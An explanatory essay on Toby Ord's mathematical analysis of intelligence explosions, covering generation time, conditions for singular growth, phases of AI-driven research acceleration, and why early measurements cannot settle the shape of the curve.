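A process could follow A × log A if the two factors came from different sources. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity grows in proportion to log A because they learn from each other's work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge. Ord thinks the case is rather special, since a little duplicated work or a shortage of easy ideas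 would be enough to slow the growth. He would have treated it as a footnote, but generation time makes this kind of growth much more likely.

### The time around the loop

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain immediately helped to produce the next one. In practice, a company has to design, build and deploy a new system before the system can contribute anything. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear reactions.

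*Why AI may not foom*, a reply to Yudkowsky, objects that his example of the nuclear pile is little help in predicting how fast an AI would improve. The figures for Fermi's pile support the objection. The pile ran with a multiplication factor, k, of 1.0006, so the number of neutrons took about 1,155 generations to double. That took two minutes, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Generations were this long only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the pile had reached the same k without the late neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. So k alone doesn't determine whether people can control the reaction.

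Shorter generations can also turn steady progress into singular growth. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, estimated that self-improving AI would arrive somewhere between 1991 and 2045, and considered what might follow. In Ord's version of his example, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers themselves, so they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The total time is:

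2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After four years the computers would be infinitely fast. Yudkowsky did the same calculation with a first doubling of 18 months and got infinite speed after 36 months. He took this as a reason to think that researchers who run on computers would outpace the old trend, though he didn't expect speed to become infinite. The example is about chips, but the arithmetic would be the same for software that doubled the speed of AI researchers on existing chips.

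Ord credits Moravec with showing that the machines don't have to double in speed every time for the total time to stay finite. Suppose the first round takes a year. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 12 months, 3 months, about 40 days and so on, for a total of less than 20 months. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the rounds take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, and the total grows without limit.

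Ord's theorem covers all such cases. Let T_n be the time that the nth round takes and ΔA_n the gain in A during that round. Growth is singular if and only if:

Σ T_n converges and Σ ΔA_n diverges to +∞

In words, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up without limit.

Singular growth requires the times of the rounds to have a finite sum and the total gains to grow without limit. If the times have no finite sum, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and because each adds a finite amount, A is still finite on that date. If the gains stay below some fixed total, A can never rise above its starting value plus that total. When both conditions hold, every round finishes by a definite date, and by then A has exceeded every finite level.

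Any minimum generation time, however short, therefore rules out singular growth. If each round takes at least a day, at most 365 rounds can finish in a year, and 365 finite gains add up to a finite total.

Larger gains can't get around this limit. Suppose each round takes three months and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 over 15 months. The continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity after three months. In the fifth round A rises 1,807-fold, which is equivalent to doubling about every eight days, but the round still takes three months. A forecaster who tracked only the doubling time would see it shrink towards zero and might wrongly conclude that A would reach infinity in a finite time.

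Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might redesign its scaffold in seconds, but designing a better pretraining process takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold around an unchanged model will probably run out of useful changes. AI could shorten the slower loops too, but each probably contains some step with a minimum duration.

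### From human speed to machine speed

If generation time has a minimum, an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. At first, people do the research and A grows exponentially at its usual pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations are as short as they can be, the growth rate settles at a much higher level, provided each generation still improves the AI by about the same percentage. Finally, the improvements start to run out and A levels off.

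If Solomonoff's example has a floor of three months per round, the first four rounds still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, so the computers are 16 times as fast after 45 months. From then on, every round takes three months, and speed rises 16-fold each year. In the original example the computers are infinitely fast after four years. With the floor, their speed stays finite, but it has doubled five times by then and 29 times after ten years, a gain of more than 500 million-fold.

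Growth in the adjusted example is faster than exponential only while the rounds are getting shorter. If each round added a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed percentage, the floor would limit growth more, and progress would eventually become linear.

Ord lists several reasons the plateau could be well below the highest possible intelligence. The best neural network may be much worse than the best possible program for the same chips, and the available training data may lack what an AI needs to learn certain skills. The process could also stall because of some weakness in the AI that started it, so two explosions with different starting points might end at different levels.

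The last phase, when growth levels off, is hard to predict from the early ones. The simplest equation for levelling off multiplies the usual growth rate by 1 − A/M, where M is the maximum value of A. When A is a hundredth of M, growth is only 1% slower than it would be without a maximum, a difference too small for any measure of AI progress to detect. By the time the growth rate has halved, A is already half of M and can at most double.

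### Why measurements can't settle it

Suppose a company let AI do all its research, published complete data for two years, and saw progress speed up throughout. Ord concludes that even these data wouldn't show whether growth was singular unless researchers already knew the form of the equation. Whether the integral or the sum of the round times is finite depends on the whole future of the process, because growth can later speed up or slow down.

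The table compares three equations, with k set so that the first doubling of efficiency takes about six months. The middle column is a version of A × log A, and the last is the earlier accelerating example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4.

| Time | dA/dt = kA | dA/dt = kA(1 + 0.2 log A) | dA/dt = kA^1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 times | 4.4 times | 4.5 times |
| 24 months | 16 times | 30 times | 38 times |
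| 36 months | 64 times | 350 times | 1,800 times |
| 48 months | 256 times | 8,800 times | Infinite since month 46 |

After a year, the middle and last columns differ by about 2%, which is too little to detect when published estimates of yearly software improvement range from 2.5 to 10 times. After two years they still differ by less than a third. By the time the difference is unmistakable, the AI has improved several hundred-fold. A process could also follow the last column for two years, reach its minimum generation time, and grow exponentially after that.

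Rising growth rates are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would increase about 310-fold in a year, but it would never reach infinity.

Ord still thinks returns above the threshold should make people more confident that an explosion is possible, and returns below it should make them less confident. But he also wants to know whether the returns are rising or falling, and how far companies could shorten their generation time.

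### How much progress fits into a year?

Modellers can reply that they never meant the curve's rise to infinity as a prediction, and Ord agrees that an equation can be useful before it breaks down. Cunningham and colleagues say that self-sustaining acceleration would be notable even if temporary.

Whether growth is singular is also a poor guide to how fast it is, as two extreme cases of Ord's theorem show. In the first, the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the rounds shrink slightly faster (the nth takes 1/n^1.01 years), but the nth round adds only 1/n to A. The first case isn't singular, because its round times have no finite sum. The second is singular, with A reaching infinity after about 100 years. Yet if both start with A at 1, after a little over two years A has 620 digits in the first case and is about 3 in the second.

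A company or government planning for an explosion would care much more about the next few years than about how the growth curve behaves in the limit. If AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Ord thinks this would bring many of the dangers of an explosion even if the shape of the curve didn't change. Forethought's simulation estimates how many years of progress would fit into one.

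Such an estimate for the first year depends on the value of greater intelligence in research and on the generation time, but hardly on the choice between A × log A and a power of A. If a round took at least a month, a company could complete at most 12 in a year. Twelve rounds would improve its AI about 23-fold if each raised A by 30%, or 4,096-fold if each doubled it. For comparison, chips and software together have recently increased effective compute about tenfold a year.

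Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check. Generation times would be much easier to measure than intelligence, because companies know when each training run started and when the new model began to help with research. Measuring them would still involve some choices, because the loops overlap and a company may change its scaffold dozens of times during one pretraining run. The companies would also have to report how much each round improved their AI, since the rate depends on both the generation time and the gain.
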